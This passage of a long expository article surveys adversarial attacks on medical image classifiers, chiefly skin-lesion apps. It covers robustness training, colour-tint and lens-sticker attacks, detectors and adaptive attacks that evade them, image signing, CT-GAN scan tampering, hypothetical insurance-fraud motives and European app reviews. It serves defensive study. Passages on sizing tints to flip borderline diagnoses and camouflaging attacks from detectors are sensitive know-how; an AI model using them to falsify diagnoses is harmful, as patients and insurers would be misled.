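PGD carries out the inner step on every batch of training images, and the algorithm then updates the parameters to reduce the penalty on the altered images. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times the usual computation. The defence also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, because the network can no longer rely on features that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to change.

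Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan measured this trade-off for five network designs in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025). They used 3,297 dermoscopy images from the ISIC archive, of which 1,497 showed malignant lesions, and kept 660 for testing. They trained each design once normally and once on adversarial examples with pixel values changed by up to 2 levels out of 255, then attacked both versions with changes of up to 4 levels. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under the strongest attack.

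| Design | Normal training, unaltered | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 70.2% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 12.7% | 82.3% | 73.8% |

ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, lost about 5 points of ordinary accuracy but gained 61 points under attack. MobileNetV2 lost 15 points of ordinary accuracy and gained almost nothing under attack, where it classified only one test image correctly. This is a problem for phone apps, because MobileNetV2 is designed for devices with little computing power.

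The ranking of the other designs is doubtful because something probably went wrong in training or testing ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2. The hardened versions of all three were more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images. ResNet50, for example, scored 82.7% under FGSM but only 60.2% on unaltered images. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so accuracy under the worst attack can never exceed ordinary accuracy. FGSM calculates its noise from the correct label, so networks trained on similar noise may have learned to read the label from it. The hardened EfficientNet-B2 was also less accurate than calling every lesion benign, which would score about 55%.

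Neethunath and colleagues suggest that the mobile designs are fragile because they rely on depth-wise convolutions, which process each channel separately. ConvNeXt uses depth-wise convolutions too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers trained each network only once. They describe their attack as AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, but ran only two of the four. Running the full suite could lower the accuracies under attack, including ConvNeXt's 73.8%, but could not raise them.

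### Why a tint escapes this training

All these figures are for changes of at most 4 levels per value. The warm lamp from the earlier example raises the red value of light skin from 200 to 220, a change ten times the largest that Neethunath and colleagues allowed in training. Their training did not cover uniform tints of that size, so the network's resistance to smaller changes does not imply resistance to the tint, however natural it looks. Hosseini and Poovendran's hardened network, which scored 8.6% under colour shifts, was an early sign of this.

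Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, treat hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation as five adjustable numbers and use gradients to find the most harmful setting of each. The order of the changes matters, so their attack can also search for the worst order. They train a network on these combined attacks and on small pixel changes. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet50 networks on the everyday photographs of ImageNet.

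| Training | Unaltered | Hue attack | All five changes | All five plus pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.1% | 50.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Hardened against small pixel changes | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Trained on combined attacks | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

The hue attack caused the normal network to misclassify 33% of the images it had classified correctly before. The figure was 39% for the network hardened against pixel changes, so this hardening made the network slightly more vulnerable to the hue attack. Perhaps a network that can no longer rely on fine patterns relies more on broad features such as colour. For the network trained on combined attacks, the figure was only 15%.

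Even so, that network got no more pictures right under the hue attack than the normal one, because it started from a much lower accuracy. Most of its loss on unaltered pictures came from the pixel hardening. Hsiung and colleagues began with a network that already had this hardening, since training from scratch was unstable, and training it against colour attacks lowered its accuracy by only another 2.4 points. A skin classifier trained against the worst tints alone might therefore keep more of its ordinary accuracy, though these experiments did not test that. The ImageNet training took about three days on 64 graphics processors. Training on a small collection of skin images would take far less computation.

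Rankings based on pixel attacks are also a poor guide to colour robustness. Hsiung and colleagues tested ten leading hardened networks under AutoAttack and under their own combined attacks, and the rank correlation was only 0.36 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ten networks are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer could not safely use ConvNeXt's result on small pixel changes to predict how it would behave under different lighting.

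### Proving that no tint changes the diagnosis

Training on the worst tint relies on a search to find it, and the search may miss a harmful setting. A certified bound avoids this risk because it is a proof that no change within a stated range can alter the classifier's answer. Such a proof is easier to produce for a uniform tint than for pixel noise, because a tint has at most three adjustable numbers.

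Suppose a melanoma's log-odds are at least 0.5 above the threshold at red gains of 0.90, 0.92, and so on up to 1.10. These 11 tests don't cover the gains in between, but each of those is within 0.01 of a tested setting. If an analysis of the network's layers also proves that changing the gain by 0.01 cannot move the log-odds by more than 0.3, no red gain in the range can make the classifier miss the melanoma. Varying red, green and blue separately would require 11³ = 1,331 settings, which a computer can easily test. Proving a tight enough bound is harder. For a deep network, the bound is often so loose that the proof fails even when no harmful tint exists.

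Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues studied certified robustness to colour changes in 2020, as Hsiung and colleagues note. A better-known approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Its usual guarantee covers only pixel changes up to a certain total size, so it suits faint noise better than a strong tint. Neethunath and colleagues list reduced accuracy on unaltered images as a common drawback of certified defences.

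For a skin classifier, a useful certificate would cover the ordinary differences in colour balance between photographs of the same lesion. The developer could then report the share of melanomas that the classifier is guaranteed to detect at any colour balance in this range. The guarantee would not cover a red tint on the mole alone or the soft patch from a lens sticker, each of which would need its own range and proof.

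## Detecting altered images and protecting them on the way to the classifier

A clinic that can't make its classifier immune to altered images can try to catch them before anyone acts on the result. Software can search each image for signs of tampering, but this always involves some guesswork because unaltered images vary too. The clinic can also secure the route from the camera with a cryptographic signature on each file. Checking the signature involves almost no guesswork, but it detects only changes made after the camera recorded the picture.

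### Traces inside the network

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, but that the attacks are also easier to detect. They trained ResNet-50 networks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and dermoscopy images, then attacked them with four gradient methods, including FGSM and PGD. On dermoscopy images, PGD lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 0.4% with changes of at most one level out of 255, whereas attacks on everyday photographs often need changes of more than eight levels. They attribute this vulnerability mainly to the use of very large networks for fairly simple tasks, which makes the loss rise steeply with small changes to an image.

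To detect the attacks, they used numbers that the classifier calculates anyway. Its second-last layer describes each image with 128 features. Ma and colleagues recorded such features for genuine images and for attacked versions of them, and trained simple detectors to tell the two apart. The kernel density detector measures how closely an image's features z(x) resemble those of training images x′ from the same class:

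K(x) = average over x′ of exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²).

The constant σ sets how quickly resemblance decreases with distance. An image with many close neighbours scores near 1, and an isolated one scores near 0.

Another detector calculates the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances r₁ to rₙ between an image and its n nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ / rₙ).

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4 give 26. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away. Two other detectors use the features directly, in exact or rounded form. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

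| Detector | Retina, PGD | Chest X-ray, PGD | Dermoscopy, PGD | Dermoscopy, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Rounded features | 0.999 | 0.921 | 0.955 | 0.865 |
| LID | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.648 |

The paper's headline figure of over 98% therefore applies only to the first two detectors. In another test, detectors trained on FGSM or PGD alone also recognised the other attacks perfectly.

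Ma and colleagues explain the result with heat maps. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the network's focus moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. On medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. Unaltered medical images also activate only a small part of the network's internal map, so a disturbance elsewhere stands out.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The genuine test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the detectors were never tested on unaltered photographs from an unfamiliar camera, which might also look isolated. All four attacks also used faint noise rather than a tint. Real images vary in tint, so the features of a tinted image may well stay among those of genuine images.

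### Attacks designed to pass the detector

Ma and colleagues did not test their detectors against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, but they warned that future attacks might produce features indistinguishable from normal ones. In *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, Yao, He and colleagues (2020) built such an attack for retinal photographs and chest X-rays, but not for skin images.

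They first worked out why ordinary attacks are so conspicuous. In a classifier with two labels, every step of the attack pushes the second-last layer's features in the same direction, so they end up far from those of any genuine image. The adaptive attack adds a second penalty:

total penalty = penalty for missing the chosen label + penalty for unusual features.

To calculate the second part, the researchers describe the features of genuine images at each layer of the network as one or more clusters. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered image's features and the nearest cluster, so the attack favours images that are misclassified but have features close to those of genuine images. The table gives the AUROC of five detectors against PGD, with changes of at most one level out of 256.

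| Detector | Retina, ordinary | Retina, adaptive | Chest X-ray, ordinary | Chest X-ray, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.994 | 0.734 | 1.000 | 0.823 |
| LID | 0.996 | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.491 |
| Neural network on the features | 1.000 | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.337 |
| Support vector machine on the features | 0.998 | 0.231 | 1.000 | 0.058 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.000 | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

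The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average genuine image, allowing for the normal spread of each feature. An AUROC near 0 means the detector scored the attacked images as more normal than the genuine ones. A defender could respond by flagging images with unusually small distances as well as unusually large ones, but an attacker who knew this could stop altering an image when its distance was typical of genuine images.

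Attackers found it harder to hide from the detectors when they knew less about the classifier. When the attacker knew the design of a ResNet-50 but not its parameters, the attack success rate on retinal images fell from 83.2% to 68.2% once the attack also had to look normal to the detectors. These rates exclude images that the network had already misclassified, and the attack budget was four times larger. The detectors can therefore still prevent some attacks by an outsider from succeeding, but a clinic should not expect a score of 98% against ordinary attacks to hold against a capable attacker.

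### Classifying the image twice

A different kind of check needs no examples of attacks. The software classifies the image x, makes a harmless change T, classifies the result and flags the image if the two probabilities differ too much:

|P(x) − P(T(x))| > τ.

The threshold τ is the largest difference the clinic accepts. An image of a real melanoma should still be classified as melanoma after the change, while a carefully calculated perturbation may stop working.

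One possible change is to reduce the colour depth, the number of levels each colour value can take. Another is to re-balance the colours, as in colour standardisation. The table shows both changes applied to the light-skin pixel from the earlier examples. The reduction leaves 16 evenly spaced levels, and the re-balancing returns the image's average red, green and blue to their values before the attack.

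| Change to the image | As received | 16 levels | Re-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 150, 130 | 204, 153, 136 | 200, 150, 130 |
| Faint noise | 201, 149, 131 | 204, 153, 136 | 201, 149, 131 |
| Warm tint | 220, 150, 117 | 221, 153, 119 | 200, 150, 130 |

Rounding to 16 levels erases the noise from this pixel but leaves the tint, which is larger than the rounding step. Re-balancing removes the tint but leaves the noise, because faint noise hardly changes the image's averages.

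The invented classifier from earlier, which associates redness with harmless lesions, gave a melanoma a malignant probability of 0.69 before the attack and 0.45 after it. Reducing the number of colour levels in the attacked image hardly changes its mean redness, because the rounding errors mostly cancel, so the probability stays close to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the answer is "benign" both before and after the reduction, and the check misses the attack. Re-balancing the colours instead brings the probability back to 0.69, which changes the answer to "malignant", so the check detects the tint.

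Both checks can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about them. About one value in 17 lies so close to a rounding boundary that a change of one level shifts the rounded value by 17, so the noise becomes sparser but doesn't disappear. In practice, the software also has no record of the original averages and has to use typical ones instead, so an unaltered picture of unusually red skin could trigger an alarm.

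Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, describe a related method called MedRDF. Like randomised smoothing, it takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, and it adds a measure of confidence. For their own defence, Ashraf and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an image, to remove attack noise from chest X-rays. PGD had lowered accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it by up to 16%, so much of the lost accuracy was not recovered.

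An adaptive attacker can account for the check by searching for a change that makes both P(x) and P(T(x)) low. Yao and colleagues note that such attacks can partly or completely bypass feature squeezing, the family of methods that includes reduced colour depth. A tint confined to the mole would also weaken the re-balancing check, just as it weakens colour constancy.

### A hundred false alarms for five altered images

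Altered images are presumably rare, and this makes even an accurate detector hard to use. Suppose that a clinic processes 10,000 images, that someone has altered 5 of them and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine images. It then raises

0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100

false alarms. If it also catches all 5 altered images, fewer than 5% of the 105 flagged images are really altered.

The detector may catch only three or four of the five altered images. With an AUROC of 0.98, it would catch about 72% of altered images at this false-positive rate if its scores for genuine and altered images followed bell curves of equal width. The clinic would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% for half of the alarms to be real. Ma and colleagues had only 107 genuine dermoscopy images for testing, so a single false alarm would give a false-positive rate of nearly 1%.

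Comparison checks could raise more false alarms. In the stress test by Young and colleagues, ordinary changes such as rotating the image or adjusting its brightness moved the predictions for 6.5 to 22% of lesions across the diagnostic threshold. At that rate, a check that flags every change of label would flag 650 to 2,200 of the 10,000 images. Flagging only large changes in probability would avoid many of these alarms, since the typical change was small, but it would miss an attack that lowered a borderline melanoma's predicted probability from 0.52 to 0.48.

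A hundred false alarms are bearable if each one takes little effort to handle. A nurse can take another photograph in a minute while the patient is still in the room. Asking a doctor to inspect the flagged file for tampering is less useful, because the doctor will probably find nothing odd about the pixels and may soon learn to ignore the alarm. The doctor can instead protect the patient by making an independent diagnosis.

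### How well people spot altered images

The largest recent test of how well people detect fake images used X-rays. Tordjman et al. (*Radiology*, March 2026) showed 264 X-ray images to 17 radiologists from six countries. Half of the images were real, ChatGPT had generated 77, and RoentGen, a model for chest X-rays, had generated 55.

The 17 radiologists first assessed the quality of the ChatGPT set and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. Seven of them (41%) noticed unprompted that the set contained AI-generated images. Blum (2026) reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

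After the researchers told them, the radiologists separated real images from ChatGPT's with a mean accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. On the RoentGen images they averaged 70%. According to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher, individual accuracy on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92% and did not rise with experience. Four large AI models that accept images did not reliably do better.

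The study tested whole synthetic images rather than tinted real ones, so its 75% figure doesn't apply to colour attacks. The radiologists could look for bones that were too smooth, spines that were too straight and lungs that were too symmetrical. A tinted photograph of a real mole has none of these faults, only an unusual colour that a different lamp might have produced. In the study of tissue slides, the blinded pathologist diagnosed attacked tiles as well as originals, but was not asked to spot tampering.

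A closer test uses real scans with small edits, though these edits are forgeries rather than colour attacks. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one network to add lung nodules to CT scans and another to remove them. Each network fills a small block of the scan to match the surrounding tissue.

Three radiologists diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that some had been edited. According to the paper's table, they diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with cancer removed. A prize-winning screening model did about as badly. When asked afterwards, only one radiologist reported noticing anything unusual, which was some noise where one cancer had been removed.

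Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and showed the radiologists 20 more scans. The attack succeeded for 70% of added cancers and 90% of removed ones according to the paper's results section, or 60% and 87% according to its introduction. In both sets of figures, the warning helped much more against additions. A radiologist can examine a suspicious nodule but has nothing to examine when one has been removed. Hiding a melanoma with a tint poses the same problem, except that the mole is still visible and a clinician can judge it without the classifier.

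### From the camera to the classifier

CT-GAN also shows how an altered image could reach a doctor. Scanners send their images to a central archive, from which radiologists and software retrieve them. With the hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues placed a small computer between a CT scanner and this archive, scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scan crossed the network twice and was readable both times. One connection used an encryption protocol but still carried the image unencrypted.

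The archive's supplier, which has more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice". Old equipment often can't support encryption, and some hospitals assume that an internal network is safe. Research also gives internal networks less attention. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, an overview of security in imaging archives, notes that many publications deal with sending images over public networks.

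Encryption with proper certificates stops an intruder on the network from reading an image or changing it unnoticed. It protects the file only while it travels, so someone with access to the archive can still replace a stored image. A digital signature covers both stages. At capture, the device condenses the file into a short number called a hash and signs it with a secret key:

s = Sign(secret key, hash(file)).

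The classifier's software recalculates the hash and uses the matching public key to check it against s. Changing one colour value by one level gives a completely different hash, so the check detects faint noise as easily as a strong tint. It needs no examples of attacks, and the tint from a warm lamp doesn't cause a false alarm.

DICOM, the standard format for medical images, can already store such signatures. Mirsky and colleagues called signing by the scanner the best way to detect their attack, but in 2019 they had not seen an archive that used it. In 2026 RSNA still recommended signing images at capture, along with adding invisible watermarks. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels. Tampering damages it, and the damage can also show where the image was changed. But a watermark adds a little noise, and developers would have to check that this doesn't affect the classifier.

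Signatures tolerate routine processing less well, because compressing a photograph, resizing it or correcting its white balance changes the hash just as an attack does. A clinic therefore has to keep the signed original and either repeat the processing from it or have trusted software sign each new version. The classifier must also reject files without a valid signature, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature. An attacker who controls the workstation where the secret key is stored can also give an altered image a valid signature.

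Skin photographs are particularly hard to protect because many come from ordinary cameras. According to *10 Steps to Strategically Build and Implement your Enterprise Imaging System*, a joint white paper from two health-informatics societies, hospitals once kept such pictures offline but now send them straight to the central archive. If a computer signs them only on arrival, the signature cannot reveal changes made earlier, on the memory card or phone.

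Access logs record who opened or replaced a file. They matter most for detecting changes by staff with legitimate access, whom encryption does not stop. A log does not prevent a change, but it can show that someone replaced an image between capture and diagnosis. The clinic can then compare the file with a backup.

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) offers current advice for radiology departments. This white paper by the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) replaces guidance from 2019. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists its main measures, which include access controls, encryption, backups, prompt security updates and allowing only approved programs to run. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging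 Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* adds that departments using AI should monitor for adversarial threats.

Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that four of the white paper's authors presented the advice at SIIM's 2026 meeting. One of them warned against loading unchecked discs and USB drives into a hospital's system. Po-Hao Chen, who led the white paper, said that no published data existed on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Much of the advice, as these reports describe it, concerns stolen data and ransomware, which locks a hospital out of its files. A clinic would notice ransomware but may never notice a few recoloured images. Access controls and encryption help against both, but the drills for restoring service would not reveal altered images.

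### When the camera records the wrong colours

None of this protection works against a tinted sticker on the lens, because the picture is already tinted when the device signs it. Every later check confirms that nobody has altered the file since. The checks also pass if an attacker edits a photograph, displays it on a monitor and uses the device to photograph the screen, because the signature proves which device took the picture but not that a patient was in front of it.

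A reference chart with known colours could reveal the sticker, because light from the chart passes through the same film. The table shows how a chart's pale grey patch and nearly black patch would appear under the warm lamp and through the reddish sticker patch from the earlier examples, if the camera recorded light in proportion to its strength.

| Chart patch | True values | Warm lamp | Sticker |
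|---|---|---|---|
| Pale grey | 220, 220, 220 | 242, 220, 198 | 220, 184, 188 |
| Nearly black | 20, 20, 20 | 22, 20, 18 | 60, 24, 28 |

The lamp hardly affects the dark patch, but the sticker adds light of its own and triples the patch's red value. A straight line through the two red readings gives

recorded red = 0.8 × true red + 44,

and the extra 44 is the sign of something between the chart and the sensor. Glare on the lens also adds light, so a flagged picture should lead someone to clean the lens and try again.

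The chart shows the tint only in its own part of the frame, but a sticker's dots tint different parts differently, so patches arranged around the lesion would work better than a chart in one corner. The software should also crop out the chart before classification so that the classifier can't use it as a shortcut feature. An attacker who can reach the camera may also be able to swap the chart for one printed in the wrong colours, which would make the correction add a tint to an unaltered picture.

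Taking several photographs of the same mole can help reveal a sticker without a chart. The sticker's patches stay fixed in the frame, so the mole passes from one patch to another when the photographer moves or turns the camera. Comparing the diagnoses would cause many false alarms, because Young and colleagues' classifier often gave different answers for untampered photographs of the same lesion. It would be better to compare the colours of the same piece of skin at different places in the frame, under steady lighting and with the camera's automatic settings locked. This test would miss an evenly tinted film, but a photograph from a second camera could expose it.

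## Who would gain from such an attack, and what the rules require

Signatures, reference charts and second cameras take time and money, so a clinic has to judge whether anyone would want to attack it. The best-known argument that someone would is in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, which Finlayson, Bowers and four colleagues from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in *Science* in March 2019. The paper deals mainly with fraud against American health insurers.

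### From a billing code to an altered photograph

Their argument has four premises, and the first is that payment depends on diagnosis. American doctors often earn a fee for each procedure, and the insurer pays only if the billing codes describe a condition that justifies it. Some clinics already cheat by upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. They also describe a milder practice, in which doctors use accurate codes but choose the ones insurers are more likely to accept. For example, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

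The second premise is that algorithms will come to approve claims. In 2019 insurers already used software to look for fraud in billing codes, and many were beginning to ask for images or text as proof. Finlayson and colleagues thought insurers might later run those images through classifiers, but they named no insurer that had made payment for an operation depend on an image classifier.

Third, the party that gains also supplies the image. A clinic that wants the fee takes the photograph, stores it and sends it to the insurer, so it doesn't have to break into a system. Most outside attackers would have to work much harder to reach the file.

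The last premise is that a slightly altered image passes a human audit. People cannot see the kind of pixel changes the group tested in 2018. Experts also disagree about many moles, so a reviewer has little reason to object if a clinic alters only borderline images.

Finlayson and colleagues point out that rotating a picture to a chosen angle can fool a classifier, and that this might be an ethical grey area because a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle. A dermatologist could also alter the colours in a photograph by choosing a different lamp, and an investigator would struggle to prove that the doctor chose the lamp to deceive.

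### An operation that nobody needed

The 2018 preprint by Finlayson and colleagues gives the example of a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary surgical procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer could require a classifier to confirm from a dermoscopy image that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist would then have a reason to alter images of harmless moles.

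The dermatologist would mostly choose borderline moles for this fraud, because they need the smallest colour changes. Take the invented classifier from earlier, which associates redness with harmless lesions, and assume the insurer pays whenever the malignant probability is at least 0.5. A harmless mole at 0.40 needs a rise of 0.41 in log-odds. Lowering every red value by 11 levels out of 255 is enough, and the picture looks slightly cooler. A mole at 0.05 needs a drop of about 75 levels, which would look very odd. Borderline moles are also the ones where a human reviewer is least able to contradict the classifier.

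This attacker wants a false alarm, whereas most of the attacks on skin classifiers described so far tried to hide a melanoma. The stickers on phone cameras mostly pushed answers away from melanoma, so they would be of little use to a surgeon who wants more operations.

Other parties would have other aims. The table combines examples from the preprint and the *Science* article, all of them hypothetical.

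| Party | Result it would want | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic that earns a fee per procedure | Disease in a healthy patient | Takes the image |
| Insurer that must pay for confirmed disease | No disease in a mildly ill patient | Handles the image before classification |
| Company testing a drug | Improvement after treatment | Collects the scans taken after treatment |
| Doctor whose patient needs a restricted drug | Approval of the prescription | Writes the patient's record |

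The insurer's case is the most dangerous for patients, because people who need treatment do not get it. In the preprint's scenario, official guidelines oblige insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms diabetic eye disease, so an insurer adds noise to the images of mild cases. The insurer's case is also less plausible than the clinic's, because the insurer would need to handle the image before it reached an independent classifier.

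The drug company has the most money at stake. The preprint cites a study that found a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. The company would profit from an attack only if regulators let an algorithm's measurement of a tumour decide the outcome of a trial, which was also a forecast. The example in the last row involves text rather than images, but it shows that an attacker may believe the deception helps the patient.

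### Easier ways to cheat

A fraudster has simpler options than altering pixels, the most obvious being to send the insurer a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues accept that fraudsters would probably start there. They argue that insurers would respond by checking whose body is in the picture, and that altered images would become attractive only then. According to the preprint, skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for images the clinic had already submitted for someone else. A real photograph of the right patient, slightly tinted, would pass both checks.

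The reply is reasonable, but it applies only once insurers check identity. Until then, swapping photographs is easier and needs no knowledge of the classifier. The software also has nothing to compare if the photograph is a close-up of a mole that nobody has photographed before. Searching for duplicates is probably the stronger check, because a surgeon repeating the Florida fraud would need thousands of different melanoma photographs.

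Neither side of this exchange considers what happens after the operation. If an independent laboratory examines the removed tissue, the insurer can audit the laboratory results instead of the images. Suppose one in five moles that the classifier flags at honest clinics is a melanoma. A clinic that altered the images of 90 harmless moles and had 10 genuinely flagged ones would expect 2 melanomas in 100 operations instead of 20, which would stand out. A clinic with 10 altered images and 90 genuine ones would expect 18, a number that chance alone could easily produce. Such an audit would expose large-scale fraud but not an occasional false claim.

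A second objection is that someone who has broken into a hospital's network could change "malignant" to "benign" in the report without learning anything about the classifier. Bortsova and colleagues note that imaging systems have more security problems than other connected medical devices, so such a break-in is realistic. An outsider who wants to harm one patient would usually find it easier to edit the report than to attack the classifier.

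Altering the image does help the intruder in one way, because the classifier then gives the same wrong answer every time it is run. If a doctor doubts an edited report and runs the classifier again, the new result contradicts the report and reveals the tampering. The objection also doesn't apply to a dishonest clinic, which controls the photograph but cannot edit a result produced on the insurer's own computers. Bortsova and colleagues similarly suggest that altered images could be harder to detect than the altered diagnostic codes used in ordinary billing fraud.

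The third objection is that a clinician still reads most images. This is the best reason to doubt that a tint would hide many cancers in a hospital, since a dermatologist who looks at the mole can overrule the software. But it does not protect an insurer from a dishonest clinic, where the clinician is the attacker and the insurer's reviewer sees only a plausible borderline mole.

It also weakens wherever software acts before a person does. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of the first system that makes a diagnosis from images without a clinician. It checks for diabetic eye disease. In automated triage, software sets the order in which a doctor sees incoming images. A melanoma that the software labels benign may wait for weeks, and if the clinic sends only flagged images to a doctor, nobody may look at it at all. Phone apps for the public are the most extreme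 case, because a user who gets a reassuring answer may never consult anyone.

Phone apps lack most of the human checks that protect hospital patients, but the financial motive for attacking them is the weakest. No payment depends on the app's answer, so insurance fraud gives little reason to expect attacks. The person who takes the photograph is usually the one who would suffer from a wrong answer, so an attacker would have to be someone else with access to the phone and a wish to do harm.

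### Has anyone done it?

In March 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context", but their article is now more than seven years old. More recently, the radiologist Po-Hao Chen said that no published data existed on successful attacks against radiology departments. That remark concerned cyberattacks on one specialty and did not cover skin clinics, phone apps or insurance claims. Neither statement rests on a systematic search of court cases, insurers' fraud files and reports of device failures, where a real case would be most likely to appear, so both are weak evidence that no attack has occurred.

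The related events on record differ from such an attack. The stickers on phone cameras and the interception of CT scans were experiments. The Florida dermatologist committed fraud by operating on people, not by deceiving a classifier. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) mentions the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Criminals do attack hospitals, but these two attacks disabled computers instead of changing a diagnosis.

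A successful colour attack would also be hard to recognise. Classifiers miss melanomas without any help, so a doctor who later finds the cancer would probably blame the software. As an illustration, imagine that 20 clinics had altered images and that each had a 5% chance of public exposure. The probability that none of them would have come to light is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

So even 20 real cases could easily leave no public trace. The calculation doesn't show that such cases are likely, and there is good reason to think they have been rare, because simpler kinds of fraud are available. Bortsova and colleagues cite a market forecast that 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems through 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The forecast covered all industries and can't replace a count of medical incidents.

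### Skin apps on sale in Europe

It is easier to estimate how many people could receive a wrong answer from an app than how many attackers there are. A task force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) searched the two main app stores across 44 European countries in January 2024 and found 420 relevant dermatology apps. According to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026), 60% were for the general public and 94% were free to download. Only 2%, or about eight apps, reported a CE marking, which in this case indicates that a product complies with European rules for medical devices.

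The 2% figure covers all 420 apps, many of which were disease guides, calculators or services for contacting a dermatologist, and some of these may not count as medical devices. About 12% of the 420 used AI, and 41% of those dealt with skin cancer, which makes roughly 21 apps. Even if all eight CE markings belonged to these apps, more than half of them would have reported none.

The researchers repeated the search for skin-cancer apps in May 2026 and found 17 more, for a total of 38. Only one of the 17 had a link to peer-reviewed evidence. The table shows the share of the 38 apps for which they found public information on each subject.

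| Subject | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 87% |
| Extent of clinical validation | 32% |
| Range of skin tones in the training data | 21% |
| Comparable performance across patient groups and devices | 13% |
| Monitoring after release | 8% |

The fourth row matters most for colour, because different phones record the same mole in different colours. Only about five developers addressed the subject publicly. Fewer than one app in five described a way for users to report errors, so a user who was falsely reassured might have nowhere to send the evidence.

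These figures measure what developers disclose, which may differ from what they have done. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that most developers did not answer the researchers' requests for documents, so the review relied mainly on app-store descriptions and public websites. Some apps may have a CE marking or a colour test that their developers do not mention, but a patient choosing an app has the same limited information as the researchers.

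Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctors Express Concerns Over Skin Cancer Screening Apps Despite Benefits* reports that insurers in Europe, Australia and New Zealand have begun to reimburse some skin cancer screening apps, and that about 30% of Dutch adults have free access through their health insurance. A vulnerability to colour manipulation in one widely used app could therefore affect many people.

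These arrangements do not yet fulfil Finlayson's second premise, because they cover access to an app rather than an operation on the app's recommendation. They would come closer if an insurer covered a visit to a dermatologist only after the app had flagged a mole. A worried patient whose mole scored low would then have a reason to seek a false alarm. The patient could retake the photograph under different lamps until the app flagged the mole, without knowing anything about adversarial examples.

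In focus groups described in the same article, 16 dermatologists and 17 general practitioners wanted independent tests of accuracy and clear rules on liability before they would endorse such apps. The researchers who ran the groups considered these conditions largely unmet. Liability would be especially hard to settle after a colour attack, because the developer could blame the photograph and the user could not show that the app should have handled it.

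### What European law asks for

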